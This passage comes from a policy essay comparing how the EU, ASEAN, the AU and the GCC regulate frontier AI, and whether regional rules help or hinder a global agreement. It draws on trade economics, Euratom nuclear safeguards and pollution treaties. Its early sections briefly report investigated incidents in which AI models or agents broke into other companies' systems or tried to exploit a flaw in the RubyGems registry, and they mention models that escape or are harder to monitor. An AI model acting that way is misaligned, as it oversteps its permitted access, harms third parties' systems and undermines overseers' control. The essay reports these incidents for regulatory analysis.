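In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the EU could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

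The Commission has not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a restriction on any model. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the EU's early cases against online platforms also began with requests for information. In an open letter, also summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the Commission should now be ready to move to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify developers' claims about compute and test results.

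#### Do the duties apply during testing?

Constantin reports that some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover the incidents in which models broke into other companies' systems, since it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the gap would be serious, because developers often use their strongest models internally for some time before releasing them.

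There are two good arguments against applying the exemption. Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption is also harder to claim for a model that is already on sale, and Stan describes one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's flagship. The Act excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but that probably refers to planned trials, not to a model that escapes. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a case may take years to reach it.

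#### What counts as a serious incident?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company did not report an incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed the incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

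Euractiv points out that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Code of Practice is more specific. Signatories promise a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. But a failed attack may not qualify as a serious breach, so a company might not have to report near misses. Aviation regulators collect such reports because near misses reveal faults before anyone is hurt, and the AI Office would benefit from doing the same.

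### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN leaders announced the AI Safety Network in a declaration adopted in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network is voluntary and non-binding, and is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) states that the network will support two existing groups, the senior officials for digital policy and the working group on AI governance. The network cannot demand information from a developer or delay a release.

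The concerns in the declaration include misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm and member states' uneven technical capacity. These are real problems in the region, but they have little connection to weapons or loss of control.

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026. It had left the network's operating rules and funding for ministers to decide. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) confirms that the permanent staff will work in Kuala Lumpur. US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) reported that the network was expected to start in 2026, but as of early December that year it appears to have published no budget, staff figure, test or research. Officials may be preparing the network out of public view.

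Even a well-funded network would need developers to cooperate. Its most useful role might be to share Singapore's experience with AI testing with governments that have none. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, has said that Singapore will seek to align the region's approaches to AI governance as ASEAN chair (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*). That could give the network more to do in 2027.

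### What the AU and GCC documents cover

The AU's Continental AI Strategy places no duties on developers. It deals with safety only in general terms, through measures such as technical standards and an annual conference, and none of its fifteen areas for action is about catastrophic risk.

The published principles of the GCC's ethics manual call for safe and reliable systems but do not mention catastrophic risk, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. A government could interpret "safe and reliable" broadly enough to apply to a model that helps with a cyberattack, but the principle does not specify a test for developers to run or a level of risk to stay below.

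These omissions are understandable, since neither bloc is home to a leading frontier developer and both have more immediate uses of AI to manage. But they leave the EU's text as the only detailed set of regional rules on frontier safety that global negotiators can consult.

### Leverage over developers

Rules matter more when a bloc controls something that developers need. The four blocs have very different things to offer or withhold.

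#### The EU's market

The EU's main leverage is its market, since developers that want European revenue have to accept the Act. But a July 2026 document from the Council of the EU describes frontier capabilities as mainly developed outside the EU, so a recall could remove a model from Europe without stopping its developer from building the next one. A recall would also do much of its damage to European companies that relied on the model. The threat of a recall is therefore most credible when a model poses a specific, serious danger, and much less credible when a developer files paperwork late.

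The US government has more direct power over American developers. Cornelißen cites US restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example of how quickly models can become unavailable in Europe.

#### The Gulf's data centres

The Gulf states have land, cheap energy and state money for large data centres. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 gigawatt of it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, has similar ambitions.

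The chips for these sites need American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 35,000 of them perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ and could complete the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example in roughly a million seconds, or 12 days. Either company could therefore have enough chips to train a model well above the EU's threshold in a country whose regional bloc has no rule on such models. The AI Act would apply if the developer put the model on the EU market.

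A Gulf government could in principle make safety tests a condition of using its data centres, but the United States can withhold the chips they need. The US conditions on those chips are mainly meant to keep advanced technology away from China, not to establish whether a model is safe. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also compete for the same tenants, so either might lose business by acting alone. A common GCC rule would reduce that risk, but nobody appears to have proposed one. Iranian attacks on data centres in the region may further weaken the Gulf's bargaining position if developers respond by building elsewhere.

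Gulf state funds also own shares in frontier developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. Developers may listen to investors with small stakes like these, but such stakes rarely give investors control over safety decisions.

#### Testing expertise and votes

ASEAN's strongest asset is Singapore, which has a government-backed AI safety institute and publishes its own testing tools. Developers may want Singapore's advice, particularly on how models behave in Southeast Asian languages. Malaysia has a fast-growing data centre industry, though like the Gulf's, it depends on American chips.

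The AU has little commercial leverage over frontier developers, because its members provide a small share of the developers' revenue and host little of their computing. But 54 of its 55 members belong to the UN, and together they hold 28% of the votes in the General Assembly.

| Bloc | Main leverage | Main limit | UN votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Market access, fines and recalls | Most frontier models come from elsewhere | 27 |
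| ASEAN | Singapore's testing expertise | No common powers over developers | 11 |
| AU | Votes in global bodies | Little revenue or computing for developers | 54 |
| GCC | Data centres, energy and investment | Chips need US licences | 6 |

Together the four blocs have 98 of the UN's 193 votes, just over half. Some of their members already want to use the UN to set common AI rules. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution. A majority could pass a General Assembly resolution supporting these proposals, but it would not legally bind the United States, China or the companies based there.

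## Why regional agreement might help or hinder a global one

Economists argued about regional and global agreements, mostly about trade, long before anyone regulated AI. *Regionalism and multilateralism* (2010) traces the debate to the 1940s, when governments were designing the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty behind today's world trade rules. John Maynard Keynes at first defended Britain's right to keep preferential tariffs within its empire. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, wanted each country to charge all its trading partners the same tariffs.

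The debate revived around 1990, when Canada and Mexico sought regional deals with the United States and the GATT talks broke down. In 1991 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether trade blocs were "building blocks" that help to bring about global free trade or "stumbling blocks" that obstruct it. *Big-Think Regionalism* (Baldwin 2008), a survey of the theory, gives a strict version of the stumbling-block claim, in which governments would reach global free trade if regional deals were illegal but cannot while they are legal. In a weaker version, regional deals only slow progress towards global free trade.

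Whether regional agreements help or hinder a global one depends on what would have happened without them, so a correlation cannot settle the question. In 1990, many economists saw regional trade deals spreading while global trade talks stalled, and feared that one was causing the other, but the global talks succeeded in 1994. Regional AI rules have also multiplied while global talks have produced little, but rivalry between the United States and China could have caused both.

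### Krugman's model of trading blocs

In *Is Bilateralism Bad?*, Krugman (1989) asked whether the world is worse off when it consolidates into a few trading blocs. In the model, every country is the same size and makes one distinct product, and consumers want some of every product. The countries form equal blocs with free trade inside, and each bloc charges outsiders the tariff that is best for its own members. Krugman found that world welfare was lowest with three blocs for all plausible parameter values.

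There are no tariffs if the whole world is a single bloc. With many tiny blocs, almost everything a consumer buys carries the same tariff, so tariffs hardly affect which products people choose. The harm is greatest with a moderate number of blocs, when consumers buy too much from their own bloc and too little from the others.

Baldwin explains this with a simpler version in which the tariff stays fixed. Let *s* be the share of the world's countries in each bloc, *t* be one plus the tariff rate, and *σ* measure how readily consumers switch between products. Welfare, as a fraction of its level under global free trade, is then

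W = [s + (1 − s)t^(1−σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) ÷ [s + (1 − s)t^(−σ)]

As an illustration, a 50% tariff and a *σ* of 4 give these results:

| Number of blocs | Welfare compared with global free trade |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 93.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% |
| 4 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 94.5% |
| 20 | 96.5% |

Before rounding, four blocs are very slightly worse than three, so which number is worst depends on the assumptions. Nitsch (1996), in *Do Three Trade Blocs Minimize World Welfare?*, also found that the three-bloc result no longer holds once the model includes transport costs.

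In the model, losses come from consumers buying the wrong mix of goods, and no country can endanger another. Its result that three is the worst number of blocs therefore gives no support for concluding the same about the United States, the EU and China as AI blocs. At most, the model offers a loose analogy for the cost of selling a product under several incompatible rulebooks.

### Arguments that regional agreement helps

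#### Fewer negotiating parties

Among *n* parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair may disagree. The 193 members of the UN form 18,528 pairs. If the 98 UN members in the four blocs acted as four parties, there would be 99 parties, which form 4,851 pairs, or 74% fewer.

The actual reduction is smaller, because each bloc's members still have to agree on a common position. Counting the 1,852 pairs inside the blocs brings the total to 6,703. That is still 64% below the original figure, but it holds only if all four blocs can authorise one negotiator to speak for every member, which would be hard for ASEAN and the AU.

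The bigger problem is that only a few states have frontier capability. The United States and China are outside all four blocs, so the merger leaves that pair unchanged. Removing 13,677 other pairs would not resolve a disagreement between the two countries about inspecting large training runs. If they did agree, most of the remaining pairs would involve countries with no frontier developer.

An agreement among a few parties has advantages when they are the right ones. Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, cite the North Pacific fur seal treaty, where a few countries could watch one another and retaliate against cheating. For frontier AI, the equivalent group would be the states that host leading developers or control the supply of advanced chips.

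#### Tested rules and trained regulators

A bloc can try a rule before the whole world commits to it. Baldwin records the same argument in trade, where the EU had spent decades dealing with regulatory barriers before global negotiators took them up. The EU is now the first of the four blocs to test whether developers will report serious incidents and whether a few dozen officials can make sense of the reports. Global negotiators could then copy what works.

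But trying a rule in one region only helps others if somebody applies it and publishes the results, and the European Commission has barely begun enforcing its rules. Success in Europe would also be weak evidence that the same rules would work in countries without courts and a budget comparable to the EU's. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* claims that blocs such as ASEAN are moving fast enough to "make rules stick". That claim is premature for frontier AI, since ASEAN has no binding rules on it.

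Regional cooperation can also train the officials whom a global agreement would need. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that governance in many regions works through building skills, and that help from peers is more effective than penalties where regulators have little capacity. Regional training could plausibly prepare officials for incident reporting, which needs contacts and procedures in every country. It is less likely to prepare them to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, because an official trained in data protection has little of the necessary expertise.

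#### Pooled weight for small states

A small country negotiating alone may have to accept or reject whatever large countries offer. As part of a bloc, it could ask for something in return for its support, such as access to test results or money for a national regulator. This works only if the members want similar things and keep negotiating together when a large country offers one of them a private deal. The Gulf states, for example, compete with one another for American chips.

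Having many members also helps a bloc less when powerful states can do without an agreement. Keohane and Victor note that a state's bargaining power depends partly on how well it would do without a deal. A bloc of countries that use frontier models but do not build them would have little to threaten developers' home governments with except closing its markets.

Some smaller states may have more influence as intermediaries. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers can't verify one another's AI capabilities or commitments, technically able middle powers can certify systems and translate between rival sets of rules. Singapore, which has its own testing institute, is an obvious candidate. It could play this role without ASEAN, though the bloc's support might make it look less like an ally of either side. The main difficulty is that a certifier needs access to the models,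 which developers and their governments may refuse.

#### Pressure on outsiders to join

Baldwin's domino theory explains how a regional deal can spread. Suppose several countries abolish tariffs among themselves. A car-parts maker in a neighbouring country pays a tariff that its rivals inside the bloc do not, so it presses its government to join. Once that government joins, the bloc's market is larger, and exporters in the remaining countries lose more by staying out. More governments join until only those with strong objections remain outside.

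The domino theory assumes that exclusion hurts exporters and that exporters have political influence. It does not address whether existing members will accept new ones. In a 1996 model by Sang-Seung Yi, which Baldwin describes, a bloc that anyone may join keeps growing until trade is free worldwide. If members can turn applicants away and care only about their own welfare, the bloc stops growing before then.

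There is good evidence that trade deals spread in roughly this way. In *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010) built an index of how strongly each agreement should affect other countries, and found contagion across several samples and statistical methods.

AI rules produce much less of this pressure, because a foreign developer selling in the EU has the same duties whether or not its government copies the AI Act. A domino effect would require a privilege reserved for members, such as accepting one another's safety tests, so that only companies from outside the bloc had to test twice. Baldwin points out that rules meant to protect consumers are poorly suited to such privileges, and this applies to AI safety rules, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whichever country it comes from.

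### Tariffs bring private gains, but safety is partly shared

A tariff deal mostly benefits its members, often at the expense of outsiders. According to the most general stumbling-block argument in Baldwin's survey, this may lead members of a trade bloc to veto a global deal that they would have accepted if the bloc had never existed. They sell more to one another partly because outsiders sell less, and they would lose that advantage under global free trade.

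For frontier safety, the incentive is largely the opposite. A bloc has good reason to want outsiders to follow the same rules, because it gains nothing from a careless developer abroad and a resulting cyberattack or engineered disease may reach its own people. But if other countries make frontier AI safer, the bloc benefits whether or not it helped, so it may prefer to leave the costs to them.

Safety is only partly shared, though, because an agreement can reserve some benefits for members, such as early warnings about a dangerous model or access to chips. Keohane and Victor describe how an international convention on oil pollution from ships used this method. Ships that broke its rules could lose access to major ports, and compliance rose sharply. A similar approach for AI would need to offer developers something they could not get elsewhere.

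#### Cheating and a better fallback

Krugman also sketched a bargaining model in the early 1990s, which Baldwin sets out. Each government compares three outcomes: cooperating, cheating until others notice, and the situation after cooperation breaks down. It keeps its promises if

W(cooperate) > (1 − δ) × W(cheat) + δ × W(breakdown)

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Suppose, as an illustration, that cooperating is worth 10 per period, cheating 16 and breakdown 4. Cooperation then lasts if δ is above 0.5. If a regional deal makes breakdown less painful, raising its value from 4 to 8, δ has to be above 0.75, so only more patient governments would keep cooperating. But if the regional deal also reduces the value of cheating from 16 to 12, the requirement falls back to 0.5. In general, a regional deal can make global cooperation either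 easier or harder to sustain.

Baldwin thinks the model is a poor guide to tariffs because nobody can cheat on a tariff in secret. When President Nixon went on television in August 1971 to announce a 10% import surcharge, foreign officials were commenting on it before customs officers began to collect it. Governments can also punish a cheat in ways unrelated to tariffs, such as cutting aid or military support.

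The objection about secrecy is much weaker for frontier AI, because a government might hide a training run for months. The longer it can hide the run, the less it has to fear from the eventual breakdown. In this respect the model may suit AI better than the trade policy it was built for, so verification matters more than the number of regional deals.

### Arguments that regional agreement hinders

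#### Sunk costs and the switching decision

Governments and companies that have paid to adopt one set of rules tend to resist another, because switching means paying again for training, documents and legislation. Companies that have adapted may also lobby to keep the old rules, especially if those rules burden newcomers. Keohane and Victor saw this in climate policy, where the EU built its laws around binding emission targets and then found other approaches hard to adopt.

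A simple decision rule combines these costs with the value of the fallback. A bloc joins a global rule if

value of global rule − value of regional fallback > cost of switching

In this illustration, a global rule is worth 100 points to the bloc. If the bloc has no regional rule, it has to do the work of building everything from scratch.

| Existing regional rule | Value of fallback | Gain from joining | Cost of switching | Decision |
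|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 70 | Joins, with 30 to spare |
| Modest and compatible | 40 | 60 | 20 | Joins, with 40 to spare |
| Modest and incompatible | 40 | 60 | 75 | Refuses, 15 short |
| Strong and compatible | 85 | 15 | 20 | Refuses, 5 short |

A regional rule makes a bloc more likely to join a global agreement when it reduces the cost of adopting the global rule by more than it improves the fallback. The modest, compatible rule cuts the cost by 50 and improves the fallback by 40. This helps only slightly, but it could change a bloc's decision. If starting from scratch cost 110, a bloc with no regional rule would refuse, while one with the modest, compatible rule would still join.

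A strong regional rule could realistically hinder a global agreement on trade, because a large bloc can get many of the gains from free trade on its own. It is less likely to hinder one on frontier AI safety, because even recalling a model from the EU market would only partly protect Europeans.

In the table, however, a bloc gets the 100 points only if it joins. Suppose instead that the United States and China adopt the rule and the bloc gets 90 points of protection whether or not it joins. Joining then adds only 10 points, so even a compatible bloc would refuse to give up 20 to do it. If the bloc hosts no frontier developer, its refusal may do little harm, but a refusal by a state that does host one could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

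#### Rigid mandates

A bloc's negotiators can offer only what its members have authorised. If talks move beyond that, the negotiators may have to ask members for new instructions, which any one member can block if the bloc decides by consensus. The EU would also normally have to amend the AI Act before accepting a global rule that contradicted it.

Global bodies can be just as rigid as regional blocs. Keohane and Victor recount that Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to be treated as an industrialised country under the Kyoto climate treaty, which would have let it join carbon markets, but procedural barriers kept it out. A bloc's fixed mandate also helps the other side somewhat, because a promise that 27 governments have approved in advance is less likely to collapse afterwards. A fixed mandate is most limiting early in a negotiation, when nobody knows which trade-offs will matter.

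#### Rival definitions

Governments can agree to make AI "safe" and mean different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the EU and China, finds that they share much of their vocabulary but differ sharply in procedures and enforcement. If one bloc's rules covered models above a training threshold and another's covered models with more than ten million users, a small, dangerous but little-used model might fall outside both. Each bloc would also have reason to defend the definition its companies already follow.

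The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) is more optimistic, because the forums it studied arrived at similar aims without negotiating with one another. That convergence should make it easier to agree on an agenda, but a global rule also has to specify which models it covers and what developers must do.

Negotiators could avoid choosing a single definition by writing a global text that covers any model that meets either test, or that lists which regional categories count as equivalent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects AI rules to remain spread across many public and private bodies, and argues that such a network may suit AI better than a single point of control. This seems right for paperwork and test methods, but letting different bodies decide which models need testing is riskier, because developers could exploit any gap between the definitions.

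#### A choice of forums

Regional bodies also give governments more places to make rules. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the idea of a regime complex, a set of overlapping agreements and bodies on one issue with none in overall charge. The paper examined the ownership of seeds and plant genes, where at least five sets of international rules applied, including a treaty on plant breeders' rights, a biodiversity convention and the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property.

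They expected regime complexes to develop in four ways:

- Existing rules limit what negotiators can put into new ones.
- Governments take an issue to the forum most likely to favour them.
- Rules conflict because nobody coordinates them, so negotiators use vague wording or clauses that keep one agreement from affecting another.
- Governments settle many of the conflicts in practice, and later agreements adopt the solutions that worked.

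AI governance already has many of these features. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new China-backed body, cites research that coded more than a hundred institutions involved in AI governance and found no hierarchy among them. It also describes how dissatisfied states sometimes create new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. A government that dislikes a demanding safety proposal in one institution can therefore promote a weaker proposal in another.

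Keohane and Victor are less worried about fragmentation. They expect a single comprehensive agreement only when nearly all the most powerful governments want similar things. Otherwise, they argue, a "regime complex" of several loosely linked agreements may achieve more than any single treaty those governments would accept, because different groups can move at different speeds and correct their mistakes. They think critics should compare a regime complex with a treaty that could pass, not with an ideal one. But they accept that a badly connected complex can lead to gridlock or a race to the bottom, and they judge a complex partly by whether its rules are compatible, clear and consistent with scientific knowledge.

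Keohane and Victor's argument was about climate change, where partial efforts add up. If half the world cuts its emissions, everyone is somewhat better off. Frontier AI safety sometimes depends on the least careful developer, since one company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can undo the caution of all the others. Keohane and Victor separately discuss a similar case, schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, where the task is to stop one or a few countries from acting alone. A loose set of agreements could work well for sharing test methods and incident reports but would be a weak way to enforce a ban.

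*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that strategic AI lies outside regime complexes, among rival military programmes, intelligence alliances and chip export controls, and that better institutional design therefore won't help. The argument is convincing for military projects, which the AI Act does not cover, but less so for commercial frontier models, because their developers want foreign customers and so have to deal with foreign rules.

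### Conditions that decide the outcome

Whether a regional agreement becomes a building block or a stumbling block depends mainly on four conditions, which follow from these arguments.

**Compatible definitions** make it easier to switch from one set of rules to another. For frontier AI, interoperability would mean that several blocs accepted the same risk assessment, measure of training compute and incident report. This is easiest to arrange before the rules are written into law. ASEAN, the AU and the GCC could still adopt terms that match the EU's, or work with the EU to agree on better ones.

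**Open membership** lets outsiders benefit by joining. Blocs define their membership by geography, so in practice openness means recognizing tests or rules from outside the bloc. The EU could, for instance, publish criteria for accepting safety tests from an institute in Singapore or Nairobi. Recognition should depend on the quality of the tests, or it will spread weak rules as easily as good ones.

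**Revisable rules** let a bloc move towards a global text without starting again. The EU can adjust its training threshold more easily than its duties for developers, and ASEAN can rewrite all of its guidance. But companies that expect the rules to change may put off complying. Setting review dates in advance would reduce this problem.

An agreement has to include **the states that matter**, and for frontier AI this condition is more important than the others. IGCC's *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* expects the most consequential decisions of the next eighteen months to come from Seoul and Tokyo, and notes that California already has a frontier AI law in force. All three are outside the four blocs, as are Washington and Beijing. The blocs can still make an agreement between the United States and China more likely by offering text that regulators have tried, testers whom both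 sides trust, or markets that developers want to keep. But a narrow deal between the two countries on securing the weights of the most dangerous models could do a great deal of good without any of the blocs, and more than an agreement among the blocs that left both countries out.

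## What happened when regional rules came before global ones

Governments made regional rules before global ones in trade, nuclear inspection, pollution control and data protection. Global agreements followed in only some of these fields, and two careful studies of trade reach opposite conclusions.

### Trade: two studies that disagree

Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, tested whether preferential trade deals affected how far the United States opened its market to all countries. In the Uruguay Round, the global trade talks that ended in 1994, the US agreed to lower its maximum tariffs on thousands of products. Some of these products already entered duty-free or at reduced tariffs from countries with a preferential deal. If the deals made no difference, maximum tariffs should have fallen about equally on these products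 and the rest, after accounting for factors such as what other countries offered in return.

The US cut its tariffs for all countries less on products covered by its preferential trade deals. *Preferential Trade Agreements* (Limão 2016), a survey of the field, reports that without these deals, the US would have cut its tariffs for all countries by twice as much. One objection is that partners may have sought special access for the products on which they expected small global cuts. The result held when the study used facts the talks could not have changed, such as whether the partner already exported a product, to predict which products would get special access.

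Karacaovali and Limão (2008) found that several of the EU's trade deals also clashed with its global tariff cuts, though admitting new members to the EU had no such effect. Another team estimated that Japan's preferences kept its tariffs for outsiders 1.7 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been.

Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, found the reverse in Latin America. They collected the tariffs that ten countries actually charged in 100 industries from 1990 to 2001, both to partners and to outsiders. In simplified form, their main equation is

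ΔT = a × ΔP + b × (C × ΔP) + controls

where ΔT is this year's change in the tariff on outsiders and ΔP is last year's change in the lowest tariff offered to any partner. C is 1 in a customs union, whose members are supposed to charge outsiders the same tariff, and 0 in a free trade area, whose members set their own. A positive *a* means that cuts for partners lead to cuts for outsiders.

In free trade areas, cutting the tariff on partners by one percentage point led to a cut of almost 0.2 points in the tariff on outsiders the following year. For an average industry, with a tariff of 15.2% and partners supplying 23% of imports, letting partners in duty-free would lower the tariff on outsiders by about 3.1 points, to roughly 12%. There was no clear effect in customs unions.

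Latin American governments were opening their economies in the 1990s anyway, so a general enthusiasm for trade could have lowered tariffs on both partners and outsiders. Estevadeordal and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this explanation. Tariff cuts for partners predicted later cuts for outsiders, but not the other way round. A general enthusiasm should also have produced the same pattern in customs unions, but it did not appear there. And tariffs on outsiders fell further where partners were important suppliers, which is where a government loses the most from a regional deal.

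That evidence is good but not conclusive. Limão describes a 2014 re-test by Crivelli that used the same data but allowed for pressures affecting a whole industry in a given year. The average effect was no longer statistically significant, and an effect remained only for goods whose tariffs had started above average.

#### Why the answers differ

How high tariffs were originally probably explains much of the disagreement. If a country charges 30% on imported shoes and then exempts its neighbour, shops switch to the neighbour's shoes even if a distant producer makes them more cheaply, and the government loses the revenue it used to collect. Lowering the tariff on outsiders reduces this waste, but a 5% tariff causes little waste to begin with. Before the Uruguay Round, average tariffs were about 7% in the US and 8% in the EU, against 15.2% in the Latin American sample. Canada, where the average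 was about 12%, also fits the pattern. Researchers found that most of its deals had no significant effect, but the North American one seemed to lower its tariffs for outsiders.

Governments also signed the deals for different reasons. The US and the EU often grant market access in return for help with something else, such as drug control or labour standards. Lowering a tariff for everyone makes that access less valuable, so the partner may stop helping. Latin American governments mostly exchanged access for access. This difference cannot be the full explanation, however, since the American and European results also hold for deals with developed countries, as Limão points out.

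The studies also measure different things. Limão examined the maximum tariffs that the US promised in a global negotiation, while Estevadeordal and colleagues examined tariffs that governments could change on their own. A country could cut its own tariffs and still become less interested in global talks.

Neither study deals directly with safety rules, but the American result may have a parallel in AI. If a global agreement gave every compliant country the same access to advanced chips, Washington could no longer use export licences to impose security conditions on Gulf companies, and it might resist the agreement for that reason. This is an inference from tariffs, and no one has tested it for chips.

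### Nuclear safeguards: the regional inspector that stayed

Euratom, the nuclear agency of what is now the EU, was already inspecting nuclear plants in its six member countries when governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Checking that promise required safeguards, which are inspections and accounts that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a global body, also had inspectors, and both agencies claimed the right to inspect the same plants.

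Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, calls inspection of the Euratom countries the most difficult issue in the NPT negotiation. Bunn, an American negotiator, relied on declassified records as well as memory. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France, which had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom could be Soviet citizens, and had doubts about renouncing nuclear weapons. The United States could not get its allies to agree among themselves, so it proposed IAEA "or equivalent" safeguards in its 1965 draft and left the inspection article out of its 1966 draft.

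The eventual solution was an American official's proposal that Euratom act as a bookkeeper and the IAEA as an outside auditor checking its work. A Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, supplied the wording that made this possible, which let states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". The treaty could accommodate Euratom without naming it.

Neither the American nor the Soviet delegation in Geneva had permission to move from its official position. After they worked out a joint draft, each delegation reported it to its own government as the other side's proposal. The two governments presented an agreed text in January 1968.

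#### From the treaty to working inspections

The treaty left the hardest details for later. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed it but refused to ratify it until they had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Bunn explains that this gave them enough leverage to protect Euratom's position while the IAEA wrote its standard safeguards terms, which then applied to other countries too.

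| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1968 | NPT opens for signature |
| March 1970 | NPT enters into force |
| November 1971 | Euratom and the IAEA begin talks |
| April 1973 | They sign their agreement |
| February 1977 | The agreement enters into force |
| April 1992 | They adopt a new division of work |

IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973) includes Euratom as a party alongside seven states, among them Denmark and Ireland, which had joined the bloc by then. Fischer, an IAEA official, explains in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* how the system was meant to work. Euratom would check each plant's records before sending reports to the IAEA every month. It would also require plant operators to provide samples of nuclear material, and the IAEA would test duplicates of some of them. If these were chosen at random, a few could show whether the operator's and Euratom's figures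 were reliable. IAEA inspectors would attend some of Euratom's inspections and would not repeat the work where watching was enough.

In practice, the IAEA and Euratom duplicated much of each other's safeguards work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries in 1990 and that Euratom probably took at least as many, when about half the total would have been enough. The two agencies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

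The 1992 reform introduced shared equipment and laboratories and a rule of "one job, one person". At one German fuel plant, the IAEA's work fell from 450 person-days a year to 65. Across the countries concerned, it fell from about 3,000 to 1,200, partly because two large plants closed. The IAEA still insisted on drawing its own conclusions. Its director general, Hans Blix, told its board in 1992 that a partnership was acceptable but delegation was not.

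Euratom therefore both delayed the global system and helped it to work. It gave West Germany and Italy an alternative to defend, and the agreement that settled the matter took effect nearly seven years after the NPT. But the two governments would probably have objected to Soviet inspectors even without Euratom, and might then have stayed out altogether. With Euratom as an intermediary, they accepted global inspection. Fischer notes that the agreement would cover more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons.

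Frontier AI could have the same division of work, with the EU's AI Office examining developers' tests and an international body repeating a random selection of them. The body would need its own access to the models, because other governments would be unlikely to accept the AI Office's word alone. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because they can weigh uranium and put a seal on a reactor, while two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree about what it can do.

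### Pollutants: real influence and mere sequence

In June 1998, governments adopted two protocols in Aarhus, Denmark, under a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution. The convention's members include the United States, Canada and most of Europe, but not China, India or any African country. One protocol covered persistent organic pollutants (POPs), chemicals such as DDT that break down slowly and build up in the bodies of animals and people. The other covered the heavy metals mercury, lead and cadmium. Global treaties followed on POPs in 2001 and on mercury in 2013.

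#### Persistent organic pollutants

Regional work on persistent organic pollutants (POPs) began in 1989, led by Canada and Sweden. Both have territory in the Arctic, where winds bring chemicals that nobody there uses. According to the preamble to the United Nations' *Protocol to the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1998), many POPs land in Europe, North America and the Arctic, "far from their site of origin". Some of the pollution came from countries outside the region, which was a reason to want a global treaty as well.

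There is good evidence that the regional work shaped the global Stockholm Convention. The regional protocol covers sixteen substances or groups of substances, including all twelve on Stockholm's original list. In 2009 the Stockholm parties added three more from the regional list, including the pesticide lindane. The tests for adding a chemical are also nearly the same. Under both agreements, for example, a substance can count as persistent if half of it remains in water after two months. The two groups of negotiators are unlikely to have chosen the same figures independently.

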